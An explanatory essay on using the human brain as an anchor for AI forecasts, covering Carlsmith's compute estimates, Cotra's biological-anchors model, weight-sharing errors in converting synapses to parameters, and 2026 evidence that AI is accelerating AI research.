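People who use the brain to forecast AI estimate how large a model would have to be to match a person, and then when someone could afford to train it. Their answers depend heavily on how they convert brain size into model size, so it matters a great deal whether the conversion gives a few billion parameters or several trillion.

### Counting operations instead of parameters

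Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared computation per second, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), with a multiply-add counted as two. Carlsmith assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that processing a spike takes one operation, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover learning and more complicated synapses, raises the upper end to 10¹⁷.

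Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform 10¹⁴.

Comparing operations removes much of the error that weight sharing causes, because the network performs one multiply-add each time it uses a shared weight. The example layer with 56 by 56 positions performs 116 million multiply-adds per image whether it shares 36,864 weights across positions or stores 116 million separate ones. Operation counts also account for loops and idle experts. A layer that runs four times performs four times as many operations as it would if it ran once, and an expert that doesn't run performs none.

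The gap between ResNet-50 and the visual cortex is much smaller by this measure. At ten images per second, ResNet-50 would perform about 800 billion multiply-adds per second on images with a million positions. With 15 to 50 trillion synapses and Carlsmith's firing rates, the visual cortex would process 1.5 to 50 trillion spikes per second, or 2 to 60 times as many. By parameter count, the visual cortex was 590,000 to 2 million times larger. The gap shrinks partly because this measure counts every use of a shared weight, and partly because neurons are silent most of the time, while ResNet-50 uses every connection on every image. The second reason is less secure, since a neuron's silence can also carry information.

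Carlsmith also considered estimates that scale up from a visual task. ResNet-50 can illustrate the method. Its 800 billion multiply-adds are 1.6 × 10¹² operations. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex is 30 percent of the cortex, the whole cortex would need about 5 × 10¹² operations per second. If labelling photographs is only 1 percent of the visual cortex's work, the estimate rises to 5 × 10¹⁴. Nobody knows the right percentage, which is one reason Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight. They were still weak evidence that the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ wasn't far too low.

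### Errors that remain

Counting operations leaves open the question of how complicated a neuron is. Carlsmith used increasingly detailed models to calculate how much computation it would take to determine when each of 100 billion neurons fires.

| Model of each neuron | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Simplified spiking neuron, updated every 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
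| Standard model of a neuron's electrical currents, updated every 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| The deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith considered even the third model more detailed than necessary. The estimate in the last row is now much less convincing, because a compact imitation of the same neuron would lower the total to about 7 × 10¹⁷.

Counting parts can give a wrong estimate of computing power. The $10,000 chip has about 20 billion transistors, which can switch a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count each switch as one operation and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 200,000 times what it can do. A count of synapses could overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way, or understate it if a simple model of a synapse leaves out something that matters.

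Differences in task also remain, since a network that performs only a small part of the visual cortex's functions doesn't match it, even if both use the same number of operations. The compute needed to run a system doesn't reliably indicate how much is needed to train it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label an image but took 10¹⁹ to train. If the brain's learning algorithm is much better or worse than backpropagation, two systems that need the same compute to run could need very different amounts to train.

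Errors in a brain estimate don't always change a forecast much. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 percent, by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. They gave one step, running such a system for less than $25 an hour, only a 16 percent chance, and their high estimate of the brain's computation was a main reason. Raising that probability to 100 percent would increase the total only to 2.5 percent. Computing needs also affected the 46 percent chance they gave to building enough chips and power plants, but even if both steps were certain, the total would be about 5.4 percent.

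### From operations back to parameters

Weight sharing matters again when someone converts operations into parameters. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The estimate required a parameter count because larger models need more training data.

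Cotra started from Carlsmith's work and assumed that such a model would run at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because artificial designs seemed less efficient. Typical networks performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input. To work at human speed, a model might need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Cotra based that range on how often synapses receive spikes, how fast people speak and read, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds.

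Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so the model would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected designers to prefer fewer parameters and chose a ratio of about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain, although Cotra calculated it from an estimate of computation.

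The ratio of operations to parameters largely measures how often a model reuses its weights. Different ratios give very different sizes for a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second.

| Assumed kind of model | Operations per parameter per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense language model reading 4 tokens per second | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cotra's central estimate | about 30 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
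| ResNet-50, ten ordinary images per second | 3,000 | 3 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-50, ten million-position images per second | 62,000 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| One parameter for each byte of the human genome | 13 million | 7.5 × 10⁸ |

The last row is an extreme case of reuse, and Cotra treated it as a separate hypothesis. Cotra excluded pure image models from the usual range because they seemed less representative of a transformative model than language models or models that learn by acting. That seems reasonable, since most of what people do at work involves nothing like the repetition in an image. But the estimate therefore avoids the weight-sharing error through Cotra's choice of reference models, and a different choice could have changed it a hundredfold.

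The parameter count then enters a formula for training compute, the total number of operations used in training:

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much data as a person would in one second. H is the horizon, the number of such seconds needed to learn whether an attempt went well. P is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of attempts needed for training. With F fixed, dividing P by 100 divides the training compute by 100 if α is 1, or by about 40 if α is 0.8.

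The horizon affects the estimate far more than a hundredfold error in P would. A model predicting the next word gets feedback within a second, while one learning to run a company might get it only after years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude, so the median estimates of training compute ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

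### The whole-brain figure of 2022

The estimate that revealed the gap in vision also covered the whole brain, converting synapses directly into parameters. It assumed about 20 billion neurons outside the cerebellum with 1,000 synapses each, plus up to a trillion parameters for the cerebellum. The total was 10 to 30 trillion parameters, one or two orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time had.

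This is 10 to 30 times smaller than Cotra's figure. Most of the difference comes from the low synapse count, since the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. The weight-sharing error also affects the direct conversion in full, but it affects Cotra's estimate only through the choice of ratio.

The author estimated that training such a model would cost $100 million to $1 billion, assuming cost grows in proportion to parameter count. This estimate is too low if the training data must also grow. A model with 10 to 30 trillion parameters would have about 60 to 170 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take roughly 40,000 to 340,000 times as much computation.

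### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with 100 trillion synapses and counts each as one parameter. The forecaster divides by 100 to account for weight sharing, a factor somewhat smaller than the ratio measured for ResNet-50, then multiplies by 10 to account for the complexity of neurons, the upper limit of the plausible range. Training uses 20 examples per parameter, and each connection requires six operations per example, two to calculate the output and four to calculate the weight updates.

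| Corrections | Parameters | Training compute if every parameter has one connection | Training compute counting every connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Sharing | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Sharing and complicated neurons | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| The same, but with sharing only in vision | 703 trillion | 5.9 × 10³¹ | 8.4 × 10³¹ |

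If weight sharing divides the parameter count by 100, it divides training compute by 100, because it reduces the number of examples needed but not the multiply-adds per example. The third column instead divides compute by 10,000, because it uses the standard formula for dense language models, in which training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. That formula assumes that a smaller model also needs fewer multiply-adds per example.

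The correction for neurons adds both parameters and operations, so it multiplies the compute by 100 in either column. In the last column, the two corrections cancel exactly in training compute, although the model has a tenth as many parameters as before.

The bottom row applies the sharing correction only to vision, which is assumed to use 30 percent of the synapses. Before the correction for neurons, the total falls only from 100 trillion to about 70 trillion parameters. A larger sharing factor couldn't bring it below 70 trillion, because the correction doesn't apply to the other 70 percent of synapses. Applying a ratio measured in image networks to the whole brain therefore causes a much larger error than getting the ratio slightly wrong. The absolute numbers are only illustrative, because the rule of 20 examples per parameter comes from experiments with text.

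### The 2020 forecast six years later

Cotra's report gave a median date of 2052 for when training transformative AI would become affordable, with a range from 2036 to 2100. The forecast was influential, and the blog Cold Takes described it as the most informative its author had found for transformative AI. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the framework treated computing power as the key bottleneck. Since then, better methods have reduced the computation needed for training much more than Cotra expected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about sixfold per year. Cotra had assumed that requirements would halve every two to three years. At that rate, they would have fallen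 four- to ninefold by December 2026, compared with about 100,000-fold if they had fallen sixfold every year.

Kaplan (2026), writing from inside the AI company Anthropic, similarly reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

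Cotra's lowest median, 10³¹ operations, assumed 2020 algorithms. Dividing it by 100,000 gives 10²⁶, about the scale at which models are now speeding up AI research. This close match is weak support for using the brain as a yardstick, because the same division leaves the highest median at 10³³. The sixfold yearly rate may also not hold across such a wide range of model sizes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

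A hundredfold error in training compute equals about two and a half years of algorithmic progress at sixfold per year, and a 10,000-fold error equals about five years. Such errors were easy to overlook in 2020, when the likely dates spanned decades. They would matter much more in a forecast for the next few years, but most such forecasts no longer depend on the brain.

### Forecasts from measured progress

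The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model that still needs an estimate of how much progress it will take before AI can fully automate coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group had been basing this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and had begun to also use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. These measurements replace the brain, which Cotra's report used for the same purpose, but they are also hard to convert into a target. Nobody knows, for example, how long a task AI would have to complete before a company could do without human programmers.

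Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. Their most important evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

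Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out faster, which raises the estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

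This argument doesn't use neuron or synapse counts, so weight sharing and the complexity of neurons can't affect it. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Data on how well OpenAI's models predict text offer a partial check from another company. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Forecasters can now directly observe AI improving AI research, which tells them more about the next few years than synapse counts do.

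### Arguments that still start from the brain

Comparisons with the brain still matter to people who expect today's language models to run into limits. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that a different kind of AI will eventually overtake these models. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that no one has yet reproduced. Once someone does, human-level AI could need far less computation than large language models use. Byrnes also made the LessWrong estimate of at most 10¹⁴ operations per second.

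Measurements of current models can't easily refute Byrnes's argument, because it concerns an algorithm they don't use. The brain shows that a system can reach human ability with one lifetime of experience, however many parameters a synapse is worth. The main uncertainty for the argument is how long it will take to discover the algorithm, which can't be determined from the brain's example or by converting synapses to parameters.
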